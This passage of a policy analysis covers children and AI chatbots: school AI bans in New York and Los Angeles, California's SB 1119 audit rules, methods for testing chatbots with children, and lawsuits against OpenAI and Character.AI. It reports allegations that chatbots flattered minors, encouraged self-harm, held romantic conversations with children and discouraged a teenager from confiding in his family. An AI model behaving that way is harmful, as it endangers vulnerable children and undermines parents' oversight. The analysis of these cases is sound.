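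The ban has several exceptions. Students with disabilities keep the assistive technology in their individual education plans, which the district must provide by law, and students learning English keep the tools they need. Up to 50,000 high school students can join one of five teacher-supervised pilots. One of the pilot tools, Edia, coaches students through maths problems for 20 minutes a week, only in class, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*.

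Los Angeles restricted more age groups, blocking generative AI on district laptops and tablets for students in all grades, but said less about what it would allow. Previously, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. The district told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would stay while it reviewed safeguards and how AI is used in teaching. LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* reports that members of the elected school board learned of the decision at the first meeting of their AI committee. The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, largely agreed with the decision.

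| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students affected | Nearly 600,000, up to eighth grade | About 378,000, in all grades |
| Length | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |
| Main method | Bans software with generative AI for students | Blocks AI tools on district devices and accounts |
| Next step | A coalition reports in April 2027 | A board committee meets until April 2027 and recommends a policy |

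New York's rules became much stricter within six months. A draft in March left most decisions about student use to individual teachers. After a backlash, the schools chancellor admitted the draft had "missed the mark", according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. More than half of the City Council then signed a letter asking the city to stop expanding AI in classrooms.

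The city promises to spend the year studying AI's effects, but its pilots involve only high school students, so they can't show whether a reading tutor helps or harms an eight-year-old. Even the evidence on high school students may be limited, because the district was still developing a "limited evaluation plan" when it described the pilots to families.

### Why bans are hard to enforce

A web filter can block ChatGPT's address fairly easily, but blocking AI inside software that a school already uses is much harder. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, Klein (2026) cites design programs, translation apps and tools that read text aloud. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told her that districts probably mean to turn off chatbots and tools that write essays or solve maths problems, and that odd cases will keep coming up.

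Google has tested districts' control more than any other company, because its software and laptops dominate American schools. In August it opened its Gemini chatbot to students of all ages through Google Classroom, in districts that had already given students access to Gemini. Google had announced the plan in June and said administrators could switch Gemini off. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that an Ohio principal still learned of the change from a news story. Other companies were more cautious. Microsoft left Copilot off by default and limited it to students aged 13 and over, and Anthropic limited its classroom product to teachers.

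After an outcry, Google said on 3 November that it would give schools more control over Gemini but less over Google Search. Both would be off for school students until administrators turned them on, and a school that refused the AI tools would lose Search too (ABC News, *Google will cut off search access for students*, 2026). The change is due to start in January (LA School Report, *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools*). Gonez called the change an effort to "hold school districts hostage" (Merod, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*, 2026).

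The AI in Google Search can do the homework that a ban is supposed to protect. In tests for Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools*, it completed all 180 homework assignments it was given and missed signs of suicide risk. Google replied that the tests used "ambiguous and contrived queries" that don't reflect real use (PBS News' *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children*). That objection is reasonable for the safety tests but less so for the homework result, since students do type homework questions into a search engine.

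The Los Angeles school district first told students not to interact with the AI summaries. It has since blocked the summaries, reportedly with another company's app. The district made no formal announcement, and the change surprised parents and students, according to PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). A small district may not have the staff or money to do the same.

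Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, told Klein that it is a "lazy argument" to give up on bans because AI is everywhere. She has a point, since a ban that stops most essay-writing tools can be useful even if it misses a layout feature in PowerPoint. Google's retreat on Gemini also suggests that schools and parents can change a product's default settings when enough of them object.

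### From a teacher's request to approval

Suppose an English teacher at a New York high school wants her class to use an AI writing tool. Her request has to clear several checks, roughly in this order:

1. The school checks whether the city's AI policy allows the tool. For an ordinary English class, that means choosing one of the five pilots, and the district reviews each school's application.
2. The company goes through the district's privacy and security review, known as ERMA. Under New York's Education Law 2-d, it must sign an agreement on student data, explain what it collects and how it protects it, and meet recognised security standards.
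3. The school follows the purchasing rules. It can't accept free software that would normally cost money, which rules out a common way for companies to get into classrooms.
4. The district lists the approved tool on a website for staff, and the school informs families whose children will take part.

A federal law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), also limits what the school can share. It gives parents access to their child's school records and generally requires the school to get their consent before disclosing those records. But the school can give records to a company without asking each parent if the company does work the school would otherwise do itself and the school controls how the company uses the records.

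For students under 13, the FTC has long let schools give COPPA consent on parents' behalf, provided that the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. In 2024 the agency proposed adding that permission to the COPPA rule, but it left the provision out of the 2025 amendments, so schools still rely on FTC guidance.

School consent saves a teacher from collecting 30 forms before a lesson, but a parent may get no separate chance to refuse. Companies have exceeded the limits on school consent. In 2023 the FTC accused Edmodo, an online classroom platform, of using children's data for advertising and relying on schools for consent without properly explaining its practices to them. For more sensitive features, a company may require the school to ask parents directly. Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users* says administrators must get parental consent before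 students under 18 link their school accounts to use voice or face recognition.

These checks cover data protection much better than teaching quality. The mayor's office promises a review of every tool's safety, ethics and evidence of learning, but the district says it is still building the capacity to assess bias and effectiveness, and that ERMA currently covers only privacy and security. A chatbot could therefore pass ERMA and still give students bad explanations.

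School districts can't always rely on an AI vendor's promises. In March 2024, the Los Angeles district launched Ed, a custom AI platform that was supposed to tailor education to each student. The company that built it collapsed within months, and *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) describes the platform as a failure. A district that offers its own chatbot may also take on an operator's legal duties. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June draft of California's SB 1119 exempted colleges, but not schools, from its definition of an operator.

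England's Department for Education published safety expectations for suppliers of generative AI products in January 2025, including on filtering, monitoring, security, privacy and testing. An expanded version from January 2026 adds standards on manipulation, mental health, and children's cognitive, social and emotional development. Under these standards, for example, products should encourage students to think before giving them a full answer, and should avoid flattering them or pretending to be a person.

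The English standards address what a chatbot says, which New York's privacy review doesn't. Their weakness is that a supplier can describe its product as compliant without a government laboratory having tested it, and few schools can run thousands of test conversations themselves. A school can still do a modest check. Leslie Eaves of the Southern Regional Education Board, which has published a checklist for buying AI, told Education Week (2026) that adults should try a tool before students do.

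### Explaining the work or doing it

The best summary of the evidence on learning is *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), published in November by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford. They drew on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education. Only 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Of the 868 papers they considered for the update, 201 used experiments or similar designs, and only 32 met the standard.

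The studies suggest AI is more likely to help when it explains material than when it produces the work. In one experiment, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical subject and wrote an essay, using either AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more immediately afterwards and a week later. Those who had mainly used AI for explanations kept more of the gain than those who had it draft the essay. But students chose how to use the AI, so the more diligent ones may have asked for more explanations.

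Other studies found that students can complete work with AI without understanding it well. Beginners on a Canadian programming course did well on a task when ChatGPT wrote complete solutions, but often didn't understand the code. Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI and then did worse on a surprise test of the concepts.

AI explanations don't reliably help either. Several studies found no benefit over ordinary teaching materials. The evidence conflicts on whether an AI tutor should withhold answers, as England's standards encourage. In one study, Turkish high school students who practised with a hint-based tutor did better on an exam than those who used a general chatbot. But in a newer experiment with 199 American college students, those who got the answer and an explanation immediately scored higher than those who had to work through hints first. A rule requiring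 every product to give hints first would go beyond this evidence.

It is also hard to write the distinction into a ban on particular products, because a student can ask a chatbot why three-quarters is more than two-thirds, then paste in the whole worksheet. Schools have more control over the task, and can allow AI for practice, then set a test without it. How the software is set up can matter too. In one American study, an AI tutor improved middle school students' results on practised material only when it required three correct answers in a row before they could move on.

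The review offers little evidence about young children. Most of the new studies of student tools took place in colleges, and only five were in American schools. When researchers retested students, they usually did so within days. New York's ban up to eighth grade is therefore a cautious choice made with little evidence for or against it. A decision to give every seven-year-old an AI tutor would also be made with little evidence.

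New York still lets teachers use AI to plan lessons, though not to grade work, monitor behaviour or decide whether a student moves up a grade. A ban on student use therefore doesn't protect students from poor AI-generated materials. When researchers gave Turkish secondary teachers a general AI tool, the teachers' students became less motivated, even though nobody had told them about it, and scores fell among students of the weaker teachers. The teachers mostly used the tool to generate materials, which they changed very little.

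### What teachers want

Teachers' unions want more control over AI but don't reject it. Michael Mulgrew, president of New York City's teachers' union, called AI "a very dangerous thing" and said schools should avoid new products until someone has vetted them (Taitt, in *No AI until high school*). His union also helps run a national academy that trains teachers to use AI. The American Federation of Teachers launched the academy in 2025 with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. That money could make the unions less critical, but they have continued to make demands. Anthropic recently accepted safeguards that a teachers' union wanted for the company's classroom product.

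The California Federation of Teachers has asked for a ban on simulated friendship with children. Such a ban would go further than SB 1119, which covers only particular kinds of behaviour. It would also protect children at home, where a school's ban on companion chatbots has no effect. But simulated friendship is hard to define. An AI maths tutor that remembers a student's mistakes and greets her warmly isn't simulating friendship, but one that says it has missed her probably is.

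Some educators think restrictions leave children unprepared. Michael Martin, the Ohio principal who learned about Gemini from the news, says nearly all his students can already reach it on their phones, so the important question is who learns to use it. But he told Jiang that his school had Gemini turned off because most of its teachers hadn't been trained. Matt Alonzo, who teaches maths and computer science in St. Louis, told Education Week (2026) that schools without clear rules create a barrier for students, who turn to general chatbots that may have age limits.

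Others object to a single rule for a whole city. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University supports turning off the most troubling features, but would rather schools or communities decide because families differ. Shameka Joyner, who heads an elementary school in North Carolina, would consider students' academic skills as well as their age. Local decisions would fit children better, but each school would then have to negotiate alone with companies like Google. Districts could set minimum conditions for buying and let schools choose among approved tools.

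### Teaching about AI, and the limits of school authority

A school can teach children about AI without letting them use it. CIPPIC suggests that teachers explain how chatbots flatter users and simulate empathy. A teacher could print two chatbot replies about the same playground quarrel, one fair and one flattering, and ask a class of ten-year-olds which would help them make up with a friend. New York requires high school students to complete two 45-minute lessons on topics such as how AI works, privacy, bias and appropriate use. These lessons are a start, but 90 minutes is very little time to teach students about a technology that many of them use every day.

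These lessons matter because schools have little power to forbid AI outside their own devices and buildings. Los Angeles's filter still works on a personal laptop if the student signs in with a district profile, but she can sign out, and the district cannot stop her from using AI on her own device for schoolwork. The teenage version of ChatGPT runs on personal accounts, so a district administrator has no settings to change. Educators said much the same in Axios' *Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing* (2025), a year before the bans.

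At home, parents make the choice, using whatever controls the operator gives them. Schools could monitor students more there, and Los Angeles's software can already record app use on district devices to the second. Extending that to personal phones would be a serious intrusion to catch some copied homework. Teachers could more simply move more writing and problem-solving into class and give less weight to work that a chatbot could have done at home.

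## Risk assessments and independent audits

California's SB 1119 leaves operators to do the large-scale testing that few schools or parents can manage, and makes large operators pay an outside auditor to check how well they protect children. Its short title is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*.

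The risk-assessment duties begin on 1 July 2027, and the first audits are due by 1 January 2029. Both apply only to operators that admit children. An operator that checks ages and keeps minors out must publish a description of its checks, but it doesn't have to assess risks to children or hire an auditor. Any minors its checks miss could therefore be using a chatbot that nobody has assessed for risks to children.

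### What the operator must assess

SB 1119 covers four kinds of harm from a child's use of a companion chatbot:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights that the law protects
- illegal discrimination.

Emotional harm must be severe for the risk to be covered, but physical harm need not be. A chatbot that gives a boy a suicide method clearly creates a covered risk, while one that gradually replaces a girl's friends may not, because the loss each week is small.

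The "reasonable child" is also hard to picture when the law covers everyone under 18. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from five business groups, objected that auditors and courts would have to guess how a hypothetical child of a similar age would react. The groups also asked legislators to tie the privacy and discrimination harms to existing law, and the final text does so.

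An operator must complete the assessment before it releases a new chatbot or an update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". It must summarise its evaluation results for each harm, describe its methods, and cite the public benchmarks and research it used. It doesn't have to consult child-safety experts, but it must describe any it did consult.

An operator that relies only on public benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions, has to explain why. This rule is sensible because public questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then do well on the test without being any safer.

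The draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July was stricter. It would have required operators to assess risks every year, using data from actual use and considering how risks differ by age and stage of development. The final law's rules on risk assessment don't mention age groups, so an operator could report one failure rate for all minors, even if its chatbot fails rarely with 16-year-olds and often with eight-year-olds.

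After the assessment, the operator must take reasonable measures against the risks it found and publish a child safety policy. The assessment stays private, but the policy describes in general terms how the chatbot prevents harm and responds to any it detects.

### Who may audit, and what the auditor signs

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section. In one, the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury, so a knowingly false certificate could be a crime. That version applies only if another bill, AB 1405, did not become law in time. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, and under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, which just meets the deadline. The version without the perjury penalty should therefore apply, although the official summary of SB 1119 still mentions perjury.

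Under AB 1405, the auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit followed that law's requirements. A company officer must also attest that the summary sent to the attorney general is accurate, but under SB 1119 this attestation is expressly not made under penalty of perjury. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general.

The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from auditing their own work or having an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A firm can't assign someone to an audit if they worked for the operator on the subject of that audit in the previous 12 months. Auditors can't seek a job with the operator during the audit, but they can take one the day after it ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait a year. Licensed accountants may instead follow their profession's rules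 on independence and reporting.

From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may do this work. That date is also the deadline for the state to open the registry and for operators to finish their first child safety audits. An operator that finishes its audit in December 2028 can therefore use an unregistered auditor, whom AB 1405's independence rules do not cover. SB 1119 would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but its detailed independence rules, including a ban on tying the auditor's pay to the result, are in the version that should not apply.

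Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit", but audits of children's chatbots in California are more likely to come in 2028.

### Who sees the results

The auditor reports on whether the operator has set up and followed policies that comply with the law. The report must describe the operator's safeguards, how it tested them, any material departures from the law and which senior staff are responsible.

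The auditor can see all documents reasonably necessary for the audit, though the operator may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on the operator's premises. SB 1119 does not expressly require the auditor to test the chatbot or read any conversations with children, so an auditor could approve a well-documented testing programme without sending the chatbot any messages. AB 1405 partly addresses this by requiring the auditor to list anything within the audit's scope that it didn't assess and any material gaps in its access.

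Legislators amended SB 1119 on 17 and 28 August and passed it on 31 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). By then they had greatly reduced what the state would receive.

| | July draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Every year | Every two years, and before some risky updates |
| Audit rules | Attorney general writes them | Mostly AB 1405 and industry standards |
| Full report | Attorney general gets every one | Attorney general may request one "for cause" |
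| Researchers | Access under confidentiality agreements | No access |
| Public | Annual report by the attorney general | High-level summary on each operator's website |

Under the draft, the attorney general's staff could have compared all the reports and asked, for example, why one company had run 500 test conversations and another 50,000. Under the final law, they get a summary from each operator within 30 business days of the audit. The summary must cover the auditor's main findings, including departures from the law. An operator therefore can't honestly leave out a serious failure, but it can describe one mildly.

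The law doesn't define "for cause". A worrying summary should be enough for the attorney general to request the full report. Complaints from the public, which the attorney general must have a system for collecting by 2028, might also be enough. But if a problem appears only in the full report, the attorney general may never have a reason to request it. The operator can redact trade secrets and private information from a requested report, and the report stays confidential.

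Some secrecy may be justified, since a full report could show people how to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The business groups objected particularly to giving reports to academics and advocacy organisations. But the draft already required confidentiality agreements, and researchers may be best able to spot a poor test.

### How to test a chatbot for children

A tester starts by writing messages as a child would, such as "what happens if u drink the blue stuff under the sink" rather than "Which cleaning products are toxic?", which could come from a careful parent. A good reply to the first message would check whether anyone has drunk it and tell the child to get an adult at once.

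The tester then writes a scoring guide for each age group, because a plain answer about contraception may be right for a 16-year-old and wrong for a seven-year-old. The test also needs questions that the chatbot should answer. A chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of dangerous requests, but it would not help a girl who asks whether it is normal for her uncle to hit her.

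Long conversations need their own tests. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply 0.2% of the time, the chance of at least one in a conversation with 100 replies is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. This assumes that the rate stays constant, but PIRG's tests of AI toys suggest that it can rise as a conversation goes on. Writing thousands of long conversations by hand is impractical, so testers often use a second model to play the child. This costs little, but the simulated child may be more articulate and less odd than a real 10-year-old.

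People or software can grade the replies. People are better at noticing that a reply is subtly cruel, but they are slow, and they disagree. Suppose two graders each mark 5% of replies as harmful and agree on 95% of all replies. That sounds good, but they would agree on 90.5% by chance, because most replies are harmless. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

(0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

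A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, the graders agree on only a third of the replies that either of them marked as harmful. An automated grader can grade a million replies overnight, but if its designers tuned it to match these two graders, it will be no more reliable than they are.

Several research groups have published child-safety benchmarks. *MinorBench*, by Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025), contains 299 questions on subjects such as self-harm, sex and drugs, and measures how often a model refuses to answer. The researchers tested six models under different standing instructions, and refusal rates varied widely. Operators therefore can't assume that a model that performed well under another company's instructions will be safe for children under their own.

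*Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tests language models with 200 prompts, divided between ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. People scored the models' replies from 0 to 5, which gives more information than counting refusals. The study found serious failures in leading models.

*SproutBench* (2025) is larger, with 1,283 prompts for three age groups, and covers risks such as emotional dependence. Across 47 models, those that scored higher on interactivity tended to score lower on age-appropriateness. If that pattern holds for current models, an operator that makes its chatbot more interactive should expect to do more safety work.

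Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the methods are now more useful than the scores. The benchmarks also rely mainly on single prompts, so an operator that used only these three would learn little about how a model behaves with a child who talks to the same character every night for a month.

### Child-rights impact assessments

UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, promotes a broader exercise called a child-rights impact assessment. A company considers how its product affects each right in the Convention on the Rights of the Child, for better or worse, and consults children and people who work with them. It then ranks the effects by how serious they are, how many children they reach and how hard they are to reverse. It deals with the worst first and repeats the assessment as the product changes.

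SB 1119's assessment covers only harms, while UNICEF's method also considers benefits. The difference would matter to a company considering a ban on users under 18. Under SB 1119, the ban removes the need for an assessment, while UNICEF's method would count what a 16-year-old loses when she can't use the chatbot to study or ask about her health. UNICEF's method also gives more weight to children's own views. SB 1119 requires operators to test their safety settings with children and parents, but not to ask children about their conversations with the chatbot.

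The broader method's main weakness is that it produces a judgement rather than a score, so a company that wants to launch a product can usually find enough benefits to outweigh a vague risk. The two approaches would work better together, since children could help identify what goes wrong in conversations and testers could then measure how often it happens.

### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

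Under both California laws, the operator chooses and pays the auditor. Under AB 1405, reasonable pay for an audit isn't by itself a conflict of interest. But an auditor that wants to be hired again in two years has the same reason to be lenient as a COPPA safe harbour.

The best evidence on independent audits comes from pollution control. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) changed how audits worked for a random half of a group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit than auditors hired by the factories themselves, and the factories under the new system then polluted less.

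California could copy much of this design. Operators would pay into a fund, and the state would assign auditors and repeat a sample of their tests. Chatbots would be harder to recheck than smokestacks because their replies vary, but a second team could send the same messages and compare failure rates.

Outsiders not hired by the companies could also test the chatbots. The committee reports that 42 state attorneys general asked leading AI companies in December 2025 to let academics and civil society groups examine systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. SB 1119 does not require companies to allow this.

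### Pass marks and updates

No law sets a maximum failure rate for chatbots. SB 1119 requires measures that "reasonably mitigate" a risk, and AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Two auditors could therefore test the same chatbot differently and reach different conclusions, and a parent who reads two companies' summaries won't know which chatbot is safer.

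Regulators could set a separate limit on how often each kind of harm may occur. A single pass mark would make little sense, because a reply that explains a suicide method is far worse than one that overpraises an essay. However, strict limits require large tests. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 conversations takes about 30,000 in which the harm never occurs, so testing three age groups separately would take about 90,000.

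A year after an audit, children may also be using a different version of the chatbot. Between regular audits, an operator needs another only if it plans a substantial change and its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The operator makes both judgements itself and has a financial reason to decide that an update is minor or no riskier. A more reliable rule would be to rerun a fixed set of private tests on every new model and tell the auditor or the state if failures rise by more than an agreed amount. Much of this could be automated, so it needn't delay a release by more than a day or two.

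### Cost and the industry's objections

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argue that audits impose a heavy burden and generally don't improve safety. They say companies covered by the EU's Digital Services Act have spent millions of dollars on audits, have few qualified auditors to choose from, and begin each audit as soon as the last one ends.

SB 1119's final text addresses some of this. It requires audits every two years, an interval also suggested by Oakland Privacy, a group that wanted a stronger bill. One audit can cover several comparable chatbots, and an audit under another law counts if its scope is substantially similar. Accepting other audits also partly addresses an objection from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group. It opposed AB 1405 and a related bill because California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were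 still developing. OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

The business groups make a better argument about expertise. Researchers who have spent their careers studying children and technology still disagree about how technology affects children, so an auditing firm is unlikely to settle the question. But auditors can check compliance with much of the law without settling it. They can test whether a child's account starts with memory turned off, or whether the chatbot offers a crisis line when a test user mentions suicide. The objection is much stronger for emotional dependence, because no test can yet measure its long-term effects on children.

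TechNet, another trade group, argues that strong internal evaluations can protect children just as well, without requiring companies to show outsiders sensitive technical information. Some companies probably do test well. But internal review can fail, as it did at Meta, where staff from several departments approved rules that allowed romantic conversations with children.

Cost is a problem for small firms. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, told legislators that the cost of audits would fall disproportionately on its members. The state's costs may also raise the price of audits. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the registry. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year and presumably pass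 it on to operators.

Legislators dealt with the problem by exempting operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. These operators must still assess their risks, but no outsider will routinely check the assessments. Until then, the audit requirement will apply to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, but probably not to most specialised companion apps. A legislative analysis of SB 1119 includes an estimate that there are more than 100 such apps worldwide. Australia's regulator found that two of them, Nomi and Chub AI, had no safety staff, so some of the companies that most need an outside check will probably be exempt.

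Revenue is a poor measure of the danger to children. A threshold based on the number of child users would be better, though it would depend on good age checks. The state could also offer small operators a standard test for a modest fee. It would be less thorough than a full audit, but a company with ten employees could afford it, and parents could compare the results.

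## Attorneys general, regulators and lawsuits

A small companion app that doesn't need an audit under California law until 2032 can still be sued. State officials can sue under existing consumer-protection laws, and a family can seek damages for harm to a child. A company can also ask a court to strike down a chatbot law by arguing that it restricts free speech.

### The states' letter

On 9 December 2025 the attorneys general of 38 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories wrote to twelve AI companies. The signatories listed in the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) don't include California, although ten of the twelve companies gave addresses there. Nguyen and colleagues report that California's attorney general, together with Delaware's, had separately put OpenAI "on notice".

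In the letter, the Attorneys General (2025) argued that flattering or misleading chatbot replies may break existing laws. These laws require companies to warn users of risks, protect children's privacy online and avoid selling defective products or using unfair or deceptive practices. In many states it is also a crime to encourage someone to commit an offence or to give mental health advice without a licence, and the attorneys general suggested that developers could be held responsible if their chatbot does either.

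The attorneys general made 16 demands and gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to them. Several go further than New York's or California's chatbot laws, such as the demands that companies keep revenue out of safety decisions, recall a chatbot if they can't stop its dangerous replies, and notify users who have received harmful ones.

The letter didn't bind anyone, but it may matter in later cases because a company that received a detailed warning will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

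### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges that the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). It brought consumer-protection and product-liability claims, and also accused OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent (State AG Report, *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). It wants the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

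On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged self-harm. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

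The states suing OpenAI want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want the courts to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). That demand has little to do with children and seems ambitious for a state consumer-protection case.

The suits are less than two months old, and the allegations still have to be proved. OpenAI replied that it already has parental controls, break reminders and a safer version for teenagers. It says teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or other productive purposes. But a low average doesn't disprove the states' case, because a small group of teenagers could spend hours a day on ChatGPT and suffer most of the harm.

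The states are following a strategy that worked against Meta. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer newsletter article, reports that a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties after the state argued that Meta had called its platforms safe for children while knowing they were not. In August 2026, a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, bringing the total to $942 million. That month, Meta also agreed to settle with nearly every state for up to $18 billion.

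Deception claims are useful to states because they generally don't require proof that a chatbot caused a particular child's injury, only that the company misled consumers about something important. OpenAI's promises to parents could therefore become evidence. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test in which two of four parents with linked accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the result would count as deception only if OpenAI had led parents to expect an alert in those situations.

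### The FTC's two inquiries

In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they approve characters, make money from engagement and enforce their age limits. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave them 45 days to answer.

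The commissioners approved the orders 3–0 under the FTC's power to conduct studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. Such a study can reveal practices that outsiders can't test, but it may take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, the companion study would take nearly four years.

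The second inquiry could lead to a lawsuit much sooner. In September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). In October, Axios reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). In subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, the FTC asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and it also plans to make executives testify, according to Axios's unnamed source (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026).

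This investigation concerns consumers in general, so it may reveal little about children's attachment to chatbots. It could still help parents if the marketing documents show that a company promised more safety than its own tests supported.

### Two families' cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that he had become dependent on the company's chatbots over several months, that they had had romantic and sexual conversations with him, and that the app had failed to get him help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

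Garcia argued that the app was a defective product. Under product liability law, a company that sells a dangerously designed product may owe damages even if it wasn't careless. She also claimed that Character.AI had failed to warn users and parents of the risks. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the conversations were protected speech.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She ruled that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design rather than ideas or expressions in it. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. The tone of a reply is harder to classify, because the company shapes it in training but the child receives it as words. Conway also let claims against Google proceed, so a company that supplies technology for another firm's chatbot may share the liability.

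In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case over Sewell's death, as well as cases brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts five settled wrongful-death cases against companion platforms, although some of the children in those cases survived. No jury decided whether Character.AI's design was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

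Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in a California court in August 2025, four months after he died at 16. According to their complaint, he began by using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They allege that it discussed his suicidal plans with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, although OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. They too claim defective design and failure to warn. In October they added an allegation that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards before his death.

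OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had breached its terms by bypassing its safety measures, and that he had suicidal thoughts before he began using it. A jury might take the repeated directions to seek help as evidence that OpenAI tried to protect him, or as evidence that ChatGPT detected the danger and continued the conversation.

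By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from avoiding liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously, though they can still dispute that the AI caused the harm.

### What a plaintiff must prove

A family must show that the product had a defect and that the defect probably contributed to the injury. In California a design can be defective because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or because its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the family shows that the design caused the harm, the company has to justify the design. For a failure to warn, the family must show that a proper warning would have made a difference. For example, a mother might testify that she would have deleted the app.

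Causation is usually the hardest part to prove. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the link between a company's conduct and a death. Many now make exceptions, for example when the death was foreseeable and the defendant had a duty to prevent it. But a teenager may also have had depression, trouble at school or a recent loss, and the company will argue that these would have led to the death anyway.

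Population statistics alone can rarely prove that a chatbot caused a particular teenager's self-harm. Suppose that 10 in 10,000 teenagers who don't use a chatbot seriously harm themselves in a year, compared with 15 in 10,000 who do. Even if the chatbot caused the entire difference, it would account for only 5 of the 15 cases, or a third. A plaintiff in a civil case has to show that causation is more likely than not, so the figures alone could be enough only if the rate among users were more than double the rate among non-users.

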